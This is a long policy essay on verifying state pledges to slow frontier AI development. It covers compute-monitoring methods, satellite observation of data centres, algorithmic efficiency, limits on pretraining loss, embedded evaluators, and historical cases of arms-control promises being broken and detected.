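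The test also works only if the rules forbid all training at the site. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, separates checking that chips run only permitted models, which could support a complete pause on training, from checking that training stays below a limit. People often confuse the two, but the second is harder because the inspector has to measure how much training took place. A current sensor that recognises training cannot by itself distinguish a permitted run of 10^26 operations from the first tenth of a forbidden run of 10^27. A state that wants rivals to be able to check its pledge might do better to name certain data centres and promise to train nothing in them.

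Other methods check the calculations themselves. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system of network taps and repeated calculation. The state that runs the data centre keeps a full record of its calculations and gives the inspectors a cryptographic commitment to that record, which works like a hash to reveal any later change. The inspectors then choose parts of the record at random. A computer that both sides have secured repeats those calculations and reports only whether the results match. If 1% of the record were false, a random sample of 300 items would have a 95% chance of including at least one false item.

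Developers may eventually be able to skip the repetition. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports progress on a mathematical proof that a given answer came from a given model. The company suggests such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Such a proof covers the answers a data centre declares. It does not show that other chips in the same building were idle, so inspectors would still have to account for every chip.

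Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the chip-hours and purpose of every computing job and disclose the totals. They argue that simple logs would not withstand serious cheating, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to detect a company that had spent half its chips on forbidden research. At Colossus 2, however, 6% of capacity is about 68,000 H100s, not much less than Horinger's capacity. If the audit missed that much computing, it could be used to complete a run of 10^27 operations in about 14 months.

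As of December 2026, states could not deploy these tools at a day's notice. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims any expertise, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for inference.

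### What a rival can see without permission

If a state makes a pledge on its own and does not invite inspectors, its rival has no network taps, current sensors or interviews, and must rely on trade records, satellite images, leaks and its own spies. Harack and colleagues think such methods can reveal the broad shape of a state's investment in computing and power, but they do not think these methods can reliably reveal what the computers do.

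The wording of the pledge can make up for some of this. If a state promises not to build any data centre above 100 megawatts, a rival that photographs one has evidence of a breach, even if the centre is for ordinary business. The state could still dispute the centre's size or claim that it was two smaller ones, but the rival would have a specific complaint many months before the state could produce a model there.

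A pledge to switch a data centre off would also be fairly easy to check from outside. Cottier and Bye could see fans turning and vapour rising at Horinger. A site that had shut down should show neither in repeated images, and a thermal sensor overhead should measure a roof temperature close to that of the surroundings. A data centre that had switched from training to inference would look almost the same as before.

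A pledge on the size of training runs is much harder to check when the state already has the data centres. The United States and China would not need to buy chips, clear land or lay power lines, so the earliest and most visible traces would be missing. By the estimate above, Colossus 2 could perform 10^27 operations in less than four weeks. Its roof would look no different during the run, since the data centre would already have been busy. An insider might talk, but the rival in the earlier timeline needed 90 days to become sure, which is longer than the run would take.

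Adapting an existing model leaves even less to see. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had further trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Outsiders know about this training because the city announced it. A cluster of that size needs a megawatt or two of power, would fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre, and is smaller than the projects that Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to catch.

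The chance of noticing a breach therefore varies greatly between limits on AI development. For a new campus as large as Horinger, built in the open, it is probably near the top of the 10% to 90% range in the earlier table. It would be lower if the state hid the campus behind a smelter or cooled it with sea water. For a forbidden run inside a busy commercial data centre, the chance is near the bottom of the range, so a year without an alarm hardly changes what the rival believes.

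Rivals also do not see each other equally well. American data centres tend to leave a long public record of planning applications, grid requests and company reports, which Chinese analysts can read. Everlyn and colleagues point out that ByteDance, the largest tenant of Chinese data centres, is a private company that publishes no annual report in the United States, and that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Beijing would therefore learn more about American construction from the same pledge than Washington would about Chinese construction, unless China published more or let foreigners in.

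A government could make its pledge more credible by inviting inspectors. They could count chips and install cameras using existing technology, and the government could start with a few sites, though it would give up some secrecy. Inspections would help most at its existing large data centres, where satellites reveal the least.

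## Why computing power is a weakening sign of capability

A rival that counts another state's chips and data centres still has to work out what the trained systems can do, and for several years it could make a fair guess. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) took 90–99% of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. By 2025 that relationship was already weakening. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that new AI laws in America, Europe and China largely assumed that capability came from larger pretraining, just as developers were turning to other methods.

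Computing power is becoming a weaker sign of capability, so a rival could count every chip accurately and still misjudge the danger. This is the strongest objection to the premise that rivals can correctly interpret what they see.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that on 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records. He explained that most of the recent gains in capability had come from better algorithms. Outsiders had thought frontier models took far more operations. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put the leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs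 AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in less than three days, and Horinger in about five weeks, if the earlier estimates of their size are right.

Kaplan also thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If so, a state could keep a promise never to exceed 10^27 operations and give up nothing. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 as the threshold for their strictest duties, and Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25.

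"Most" allows for exceptions. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26, and guessed about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5, which is still less than a third of Sacks's figure.

### How quickly the arithmetic changes

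Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It rises as developers find better training data, model designs and training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that it grows about sixfold a year, so reaching a given capability takes about a sixth as much compute a year later.

The earlier examples assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. This is 40% utilisation of a chip with a top speed of 10^15, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At this rate, a state with 10,000 chips needs about 289 days to reach 10^26 operations, and a state with 100,000 needs about 29 days.

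The table shows what happens if the state wants the same capability one or two years later. The warning times assume that the chips are already installed, that the model can do harm as soon as training ends, and that the rival needs 90 days from the start of training to become sure, as in the earlier timeline.

| When training starts | Operations needed | Time on 10,000 chips (14 megawatts) | Warning time | Power needed if the state takes 289 days |
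|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 289 days | 199 days | 14 megawatts |
| A year later | 1.7 × 10^25 | 48 days | −42 days | 2.3 megawatts |
| Two years later | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 days | −82 days | 0.4 megawatts |

After one year, more than six months of warning has disappeared. A state that cares more about secrecy than speed could instead keep the run at 289 days and use fewer chips. After two years it would need fewer than 300 chips, which would draw about as much power as 300 American homes, too little to give a satellite analyst a reason to look at the building.

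The sixfold estimate is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. But their experiments stopped at 10^19 operations, covered only pretraining and left out whatever companies keep secret, so they probably understate progress at the frontier.

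Even twofold annual growth would eliminate the warning, though more slowly. After one year, the run on 10,000 chips would take 145 days, and the rival would have 55 days of warning. After two years, the run would take 72 days, and the rival would be 18 days late.

Progress may also have become faster since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models predict text from its own codebase. From these results, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that prediction errors had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of saved-up research and spare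 computing power all at once. So even people with OpenAI's own figures disagree about the cause, and a foreign intelligence service estimating capability from megawatts would usually lack such figures.

How much this matters depends on what the rival fears. If it fears a fixed ability, such as designing a dangerous pathogen, the table applies, and the ability comes within reach of smaller and smaller projects. If it fears falling behind, a secret project with 10,000 chips is less alarming, because the model it would produce two years from now would only match today's frontier. Cyberattack is in between. Defenders with newer models may have fixed most of the flaws that an older model can find, but power companies and hospitals are often slow to install fixes.

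The same arithmetic limits how long some plans for an international slowdown could work. As backslashN describes it, Plan A would let countries publish improvements in algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. Another participant in the discussion concluded that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumes, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

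### Getting more from less training

Reinforcement learning, further training on tasks after pretraining, can make a model much more capable with little compute. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, though o1 also uses more compute to produce each answer. Epoch AI thought that the same amount of further pretraining would have barely changed the results. If other models improve similarly, a state with a model pretrained on 10^26 operations could greatly improve it with 10^25 more, which takes 10,000 chips about a month.

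Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognise. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts for a program to score. This is inference, so a sensor meant to distinguish training from inference could easily misclassify it. Machines at several sites can generate the attempts, because they need to exchange much less data than machines pretraining a model together. If a state spread 10,000 chips over ten buildings, each building would draw only 1.4 megawatts.

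Distillation makes the count of operations misleading, because a small model (the student) benefits from the training of the larger model it learns from (the teacher). An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the compute. A full count would include the compute used to train the teacher and produce its outputs, but Epoch AI found that existing rules typically count only the student's training. Under a pledge worded that way, a state could leave most of the compute out of its total, or use a teacher that someone else had trained.

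Copied weights require no training. Training methods can leak too, and they are easier to carry than a file of weights because a researcher who changes jobs may remember them.

### What still needs a lot of computing

The objection is weaker for the most capable systems. Suppose Nesov is right that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since cut the requirement by a factor of three. A state would still need 10^26 operations to match it, and more to match the later Fable 5.2. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next, larger model will take about 1.5 × 10^27. That would take 100,000 chips 14 months, and 10,000 chips almost 12 years.

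Small projects may also gain less from new algorithms than the table assumes. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little, or even do harm, until a training run is large. In an invented example, a new model design makes training only 1.1 times more efficient at 10^20 operations but 4 times more efficient at 10^25. If many improvements work this way, a project with 300 chips would get much less than the full sixfold gain each year, and the last row of the table would be too pessimistic.

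Finding better algorithms also takes computing power, because researchers have to test ideas and AI systems that do research need chips to run on. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning all use it. But nobody knows how much a shortage of chips would slow research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without running into a shortage of compute. This rules out the strongest claims about such a bottleneck, but one could still appear later.

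These replies suggest limiting a state's total computing power instead of its largest training run. A developer can keep every run below 10^26 operations and still use a million chips to run experiments, reinforcement learning and AI researchers. A promise to build no more large data centres would restrict all of these uses, and construction is also the easiest activity to observe by satellite.

A promise to cap the power of data centres would still weaken with age. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a state would have to cut 140 megawatts of data centres to about 23 after one year and 4 after two to hold its capability constant. No government is likely to dismantle its data centres that fast. A fixed cap would therefore slow the growth of a state's capability but not stop it.

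Epoch AI suggests a more modest use for training compute, which is to choose which models deserve scrutiny. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training starts, and auditors can check the amount afterwards and compare it across companies. A state could promise to notify its rival of every training run above 10^25 operations and allow tests of the resulting model. The rival would not have to guess what the model could do, but it would depend on the state to report the run.

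### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring a model's pretraining loss instead of computing power. When a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen, it gives each possible token a probability. The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct one, so a lower loss means better prediction. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of about 0.69, and 1/4 gives about 1.39. Pretraining loss is the average over many tokens, before any reinforcement learning. Researchers often express it as perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would give the same loss, which is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

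Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that this figure could inform shared safety standards. Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. According to the summary in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

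A better algorithm lowers the loss even when compute stays the same, so a limit on loss would not go out of date as a limit on operations does. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes a METR researcher who, speaking personally, considered loss much better than compute alone for this reason. A state that promised to keep to a limit on loss would come close to making a capability pledge, and its developers could check the number before moving on to reinforcement learning.

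Kaplan sees three drawbacks. The first is that loss does not register reinforcement learning at all. 机器之心 gives figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

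A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

The second drawback is that a developer can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a developer could, for example, change how it ends pretraining and still get a strong model after reinforcement learning. To look worse on capability tests, it would have to make its product worse or lie. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the extreme example of a very capable model built never to produce the letter Z. Such a model gives zero probability to any token that contains the letter, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one, and it may be unclear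 whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

The third drawback Kaplan identifies is that a limit would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which can reward bad behaviour if they design the tasks carelessly. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) raises the related problem that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

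Larsen and colleagues see those unused improvements as a serious drawback. A developer that later broke the limit could catch up very quickly, and its discoveries might leak to others in the meantime. A rival state's warning time therefore shrinks with every year of honest compliance. They also find it plausible that further training alone could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could probably build smarter systems despite the limit. They still favour the proposal because it would slow progress and create a standard that developers could improve, and they would like it more if it also limited research on pretraining algorithms.

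A foreign rival without access would see almost none of this. It could not work out a model's loss from a building's power use or cooling. OpenAI measured its model's loss on private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a common test text for all developers, but someone would still have to run the test on the actual weights, and a state that wanted to cheat could present an older model. A secret model would not appear in the published figures.

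A rival can test released models, usually just by paying for an account. These tests measure capability directly, including the effects of reinforcement learning, but they reveal little about unreleased models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Rivals know about it only because Anthropic published the scores.

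### Disclosing how the compute is divided

Dean and Larsen propose an accounting scheme that would directly restrict the search for better algorithms. Each developer would sort its computing jobs into those that improve capabilities, such as experiments, data generation and training, and those that do not, such as serving customers and watching for misuse. The developer would publish each group's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group, and an outside auditor would check the result. In their example, capability research takes 66% of compute without a slowdown. During a slowdown, it takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

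This deals with efficiency better than a limit on single runs does, because a developer that tests fewer ideas should find fewer improvements. But the remaining share can still be large. If the owner of Colossus 2 reduced capability research to 20% of its computing power, it would keep the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s, enough for 10^26 operations in less than two weeks.

Dean and Larsen worry particularly about developers that use computing power without recording it in the accounts or that miscategorize capability research. They would like companies to be legally liable for their disclosures, which could, for example, be included in financial reports. That could deter an American company whose executives fear American courts, but it would do less to reassure China if the American government itself wanted the company to cheat.

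A foreign rival could compare the total in the disclosure with its own estimate of a country's data centres. That might expose a very large omission, but the high estimate for Horinger alone was almost four times the low one, so a moderate omission could go unnoticed. The rival also can't see from outside how the computing power is divided between research and customers. A state could reverse that division within hours by giving the same chips different work, so a rival would have far less warning than if the state broke a promise not to build the data centre.

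### Evaluators inside the company

All these measures need someone to check the figures. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes "embedded evaluators", outsiders with continuing access to a company much like that of its employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training methods as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Embedding evaluators is the first of three steps in his plan. Next, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and limits, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states, as far as compliance can be verified.

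Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposes legislation that would include them, along with speed limits on AI systems that improve AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the evaluators will come from several organisations and monitor figures such as how much AI research AI performs and how the company divides its compute.

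Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心. Amodei has suggested a cooling-off period of some days before a company uses a new internal model for capability research. An evaluator with access to the company's systems could confirm that it was keeping either promise. Outsiders could not see the delay, because the chips can do other work in the meantime. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, six weeks of improvement in methods would also cut the compute the model needs by almost a fifth.

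The first results show that little of what evaluators learn may reach a foreign government. METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings.

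A Chinese official who read the assessment would see an American organisation's judgement of an American company, but not most of the evidence for it. China could reasonably ask to send its own evaluators, but they would see information Anthropic withholds from competitors, and the United States would want the same access to Chinese companies. Evaluators from a third country might be easier to accept if they answered only a few agreed questions, such as whether any model had crossed a limit on loss. But both governments would have to trust them, and they could assess only the models the companies let them examine.

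## How earlier promises about weapons were broken and found out

Historians now know who broke many of the promises governments made about earlier weapons, when they broke them, and how long others took to find out. This section uses six twentieth-century cases to test whether limits on building weapons give rivals more warning than pledges on use do. Most of the promises came from treaties, but they forbade the same kinds of acts as a unilateral pledge does.

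### Gas in Ethiopia

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. Italy ratified it in 1928. Ethiopia joined on 20 September 1935, thirteen days before Italy invaded.

The Ethiopian government later listed the places that Italy had gassed, starting with an attack at Takkaze on 22 December 1935 (Grip and Hart, 2009, *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*). Emperor Haile Selassie telegraphed the League of Nations eight days after that attack. Mustard gas burns the skin, and most Ethiopian soldiers fought in light clothing, barefoot or in sandals. A Soviet estimate attributes 15,000 of Ethiopia's 50,000 casualties to chemical weapons.

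Foreign doctors treated the burns and described them to the European press, but Italy still sustained some doubt. Its forces made some captured medical workers sign statements that the accusations were false, and its diplomats argued that the Protocol allowed gas in reply to war crimes. The head of the secretariat at Red Cross headquarters in Geneva doubted the reports even though he could read first-hand accounts from the field, according to *Force versus law* (1998). The organisation's president later said it had kept silent because it did not know the truth. Italy officially admitted using gas in 1996.

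Italy had considered using gas from its first preparations for the war, and Mussolini was already justifying its use on 27 October 1935, eight weeks before the first gas attack listed by Ethiopia. Italy then had to get the bombs to East Africa, but the Protocol allowed states to own gas, so a government that discovered the shipment would not have found a breach.

### Gas in the Iran–Iraq war

Iran and Iraq had both joined the Geneva Protocol by 1931 (SIPRI 1984), but Iraq broke it by using gas against Iran. By the summer of 1983 Iran had been reporting the attacks for some time, but it had few allies and got little response. It first complained to the United Nations on 3 November that year.

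Declassified papers in Battle (2003), *Shaking Hands with Saddam Hussein*, show that American officials already knew in November 1983 of "almost daily" Iraqi use of chemical weapons. They waited until 5 March 1984 to condemn it publicly because they wanted to protect their sources and did not want Iran to win the war.

Four UN specialists arrived in Iran on 13 March 1984 and delivered their findings eight days later, in the *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984). The bombs they examined had steel walls only one or two millimetres thick and a central tube of explosive, a design suited to scattering liquid. Laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland both identified mustard gas in samples the specialists took from an unexploded bomb. A second liquid, which Iranian soldiers said they had collected after another attack, was the nerve agent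 tabun. An AI cyberattack, by contrast, may leave no residue that two laboratories can test separately.

Proof that Iraq had used chemical weapons did little to stop it. According to a State Department paper, an American protest in November 1983 brought a pause, but Iraq had started again by February 1984. On 30 March the UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but, at Iraq's request, did not name the country responsible. Iraq continued to use gas until the war ended in 1988.

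Other governments could have looked for Iraq's purchases of weapons materials years before the first attack, because Iraq had depended on foreign firms for its chemical weapons. The State Department noted this dependence in November 1983, and in March 1984 it stopped an American company from shipping Iraq about ten tonnes of a chemical used to make the weapons. But the Protocol didn't forbid production, so finding such purchases would not have shown that Iraq was breaking it.

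### Why gas stayed off Europe's battlefields

In the Second World War the same promise held between the major powers in Europe, apart from a few isolated incidents in Poland. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, find this astonishing, since the same governments bombed each other's cities and held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas each. (Germany did murder people with gas in the Holocaust, and Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none.)

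The treaty may not have been the main reason Britain and Germany didn't use gas against each other in the Second World War. Both had learned in the First World War that gas rarely changed a battle when soldiers had masks, and each expected the other to reply in kind. Britain planned to gas any ports that a German invasion force captured, but only as a last resort. Ethiopia could not retaliate with gas when it was attacked with it, and at first neither could Iran.

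The Protocol therefore held where both sides had the forbidden weapon ready. A use pledge between the United States and China might hold on the same basis, but only if each country could tell that the other had attacked it with AI, as soldiers could tell within minutes that they had been attacked with gas.

### Submarines and merchant ships

In 1930 and again in 1936, the main naval powers agreed that a submarine, like a surface warship, had to warn a merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it. These rules were very hard to follow because a surfaced submarine was easy to ram or shell and had no room for another ship's crew.

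On 3 September 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to obey the rules. That evening a German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. The submarine's captain seems to have mistaken the liner for an armed ship. Germany denied responsibility, and the submarine's log was falsified. The truth came out at the Nuremberg trials after the war. Within weeks of the sinking, Germany had also begun to relax its orders.

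The United States abandoned the rules even faster. The head of the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan at 5:52 p.m. Eastern time on 7 December 1941, according to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Joel Ira Holwitt's history of the decision. The attack on Pearl Harbor had begun about four and a half hours earlier.

*'Execute Against Japan' in 'Pitiless Maritime War'* (Doughty, 2016) describes an internal debate months before the decision, in which the Naval War College and experienced submariners argued for unrestricted warfare. The decision was therefore less sudden than it looked, but Japan could have learned of the debate only from someone who took part or saw the papers.

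Before the war, American submarine captains practised mainly against fast, armoured warships, and many believed that an enemy could hunt them down as pirates if they torpedoed a merchant ship without warning. The navy had developed very few of the tactics it later used against merchant shipping. A Japanese spy who watched its exercises would reasonably have concluded that the United States meant to keep its promise not to make such attacks. But the submarines needed no new equipment to break that promise, and Japan found out it had been broken when its merchant ships began to sink.

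### The Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first

On 15 June 1982, the Soviet Union told the UN General Assembly that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. The pledge was unilateral, took effect immediately and came with no means of checking it. The Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons, so it never broke the pledge, but historians can ask whether its armed forces planned to keep it.

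Most of the famous evidence is too old to settle this. A 1964 war plan found in Prague assumed that NATO, the Western alliance, would strike first, according to the Wilson Center's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe*. But the National Security Archive's *Soviets Planned Nuclear First Strike to Preempt West, Documents Show* (2005) cites documents from 1977 and 1978 that include plans for the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to use nuclear weapons first to pre-empt a NATO attack. These documents show what Soviet planners wanted before the pledge, and the pledge might have changed that.

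East German files cover the years before and after the promise. After unification, West Germany's defence ministry took over about 25,000 documents and described them in *Military Planning of the Warsaw Pact in Central Europe* (1992). In a 1980 exercise, Soviet and East German forces had some 840 nuclear weapons to fire at targets in the West. Many exercises included nuclear strikes, some of them as a surprise first strike. For several years after 1981, the exercise documents contain no plans for using nuclear weapons. Such plans reappear in 1988, and a 1989 exercise involved 76 nuclear weapons landing on the border areas of one West German state.

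The gap could mean that the pledge changed Soviet planning, but it could also mean very little, because the East Germans destroyed many files and, according to former officials, learned nothing of real Soviet plans outside the exercises. In 1983 the Warsaw Pact's commander was still telling officers to take account of "the entire arsenal of weapons of mass destruction". An exercise can also include nuclear strikes without assuming that the side running it fires first.

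Even historians with thousands of secret papers cannot tell whether the Soviet Union would have kept its 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. NATO had much less evidence at the time. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited how many large warships five countries could have. For every five tons of battleships that Britain and the United States could each have, Japan could have three, and France and Italy 1.75 each. The treaty did not provide for inspections. Scharre and Lamberth suggest the negotiators may have expected each country to see for itself what the others were building.

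The Washington Naval Treaty required a country to give two years' notice before leaving. Japan, which resented its lower limit, gave notice on 29 December 1934, and the limits ended two years later. In November 1937 it started to build the *Yamato*, the largest battleship in history, which joined the fleet in December 1941. Rivals therefore had two years' warning before Japan was free to build, and almost seven before its most powerful new ship could fight.

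Japan gave this warning itself by announcing its plans, so nobody had to detect anything. A use pledge could also require notice. But a state has less reason to give notice if it can break its promise in secret, and Japan could hardly have hidden a battleship for the four years it took to build.

States could hide a warship's size more easily than its existence. Japan screened the *Yamato* from view, and for most of the war American intelligence thought its guns were smaller than they were. Italy cheated while the treaty was still in force. In 1936 its cruiser *Gorizia*, which had been in service for more than four years, put in to Gibraltar for repairs, and the British discovered that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit. Observers could count cruisers in a harbour, but they needed a dry dock to weigh one. AI poses a similar problem, because satellites can find a data centre but cannot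 identify its chips.

Britain, France and the United States wasted much of the warning they had about Japan. In 1936 they agreed further limits among themselves, though they did not much fear each other. Ford (2021), in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*, thinks the talks went on too long partly because democratic leaders were afraid of appearing to oppose arms limitation. The United States did not order its largest naval expansion until 1940, more than five years after Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty.

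### Nuclear tests

Late in 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. Each announced its own halt without a treaty, which makes this the closest of the six cases to a restraint pledge on AI development. In August 1959, the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. At the end of that year, President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume but would give notice first.

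On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and it exploded the first bomb two days later. It could point out that France, an American ally, had tested four bombs since early 1960. The United States detected the first Soviet explosion the same day. A large explosion in the atmosphere sends out pressure waves that distant instruments record, and it leaves radioactive dust that aircraft can collect. (Small underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes.)

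The preparations were far less visible than the explosions. Nikita Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July that testing would resume, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov had passed him a note objecting. The Soviet Union then carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, so it must have had many bombs and instruments ready. The pledge covered only explosions, so these preparations did not break it.

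The United States was less prepared. It managed a small underground test within two weeks but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. President Kennedy concluded that his country should know enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

The Americans still had some warning before the harm they feared most, because a new warhead takes months or years to go from a test to a missile. But the Soviet Union had gained a lead by preparing during the pause. A state that has promised not to start a large training run could prepare in the same way and start the run on the day it withdraws.

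### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons, so it is both a development pledge and a capability pledge. The Soviet Union joined but secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and also made ordinary medicines and vaccines.

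The first strong clue came from an accident in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, where at least 66 people died of anthrax in an outbreak that began in April 1979. Reports reached the West within months, and in March 1980 the United States publicly asked for an explanation. Soviet officials said that people had eaten infected meat. This was possible, because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and some scientists, including the American biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

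Two kinds of evidence could show whether the anthrax came from bad meat or a leak. Inhaled anthrax damages the chest in a way that swallowed anthrax usually does not. Two Russian pathologists saw this damage in the victims and hid tissue samples from the security police. The second kind of evidence was where the victims had been. In 1992, a team led by Meselson went to Sverdlovsk, mapped the victims' locations on 2 April 1979 and compared them with weather records. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and animals had died in villages further along the same line.

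Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He said that the organisation's civilian work was partly a cover, and described research on antibiotic-resistant plague. In 1992 Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States and described factories that could make anthrax by the ton. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

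The accident had shown that one laboratory was probably handling anthrax in a dangerous form. It could not show how large the programme was, or prove that the work was meant for attack, since the Convention allows defensive research. Satellites had photographed some of the buildings, but a weapons plant and a vaccine plant can look the same from above. Western governments needed insiders to tell them the programme's size and purpose, and the first did so 14 years after the treaty took effect. Ford says that Russia still has an illegal programme, and the United States imposed sanctions on three Russian institutes over it in 2020.

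### The kind of promise or the visibility of the technology

| Promise | Kind | Breach | Who found out, and how | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gas in war (Italy) | Use | Gas attacks from December 1935 | Victims and foreign doctors, from the burns | None: Ethiopia protested eight days after the first listed attack |
| No gas in war (Iraq) | Use | Gas attacks by summer 1983 | Victims, then American intelligence, then UN specialists with samples | None: UN proof came at least six months late |
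| No sinking of merchant ships without warning (United States) | Use | Order of 7 December 1941 | Japanese crews, when their ships sank | None |
| No first use of nuclear weapons (Soviet Union) | Use | None | Historians checked the plans after 1990, without a clear answer | Never tested |
| Naval limits of 1922 | Development and capability | Japan left legally, and Italy built overweight cruisers | Japan gave notice; British officers examined an Italian ship | Two years for Japan; none for the Italian cruiser |
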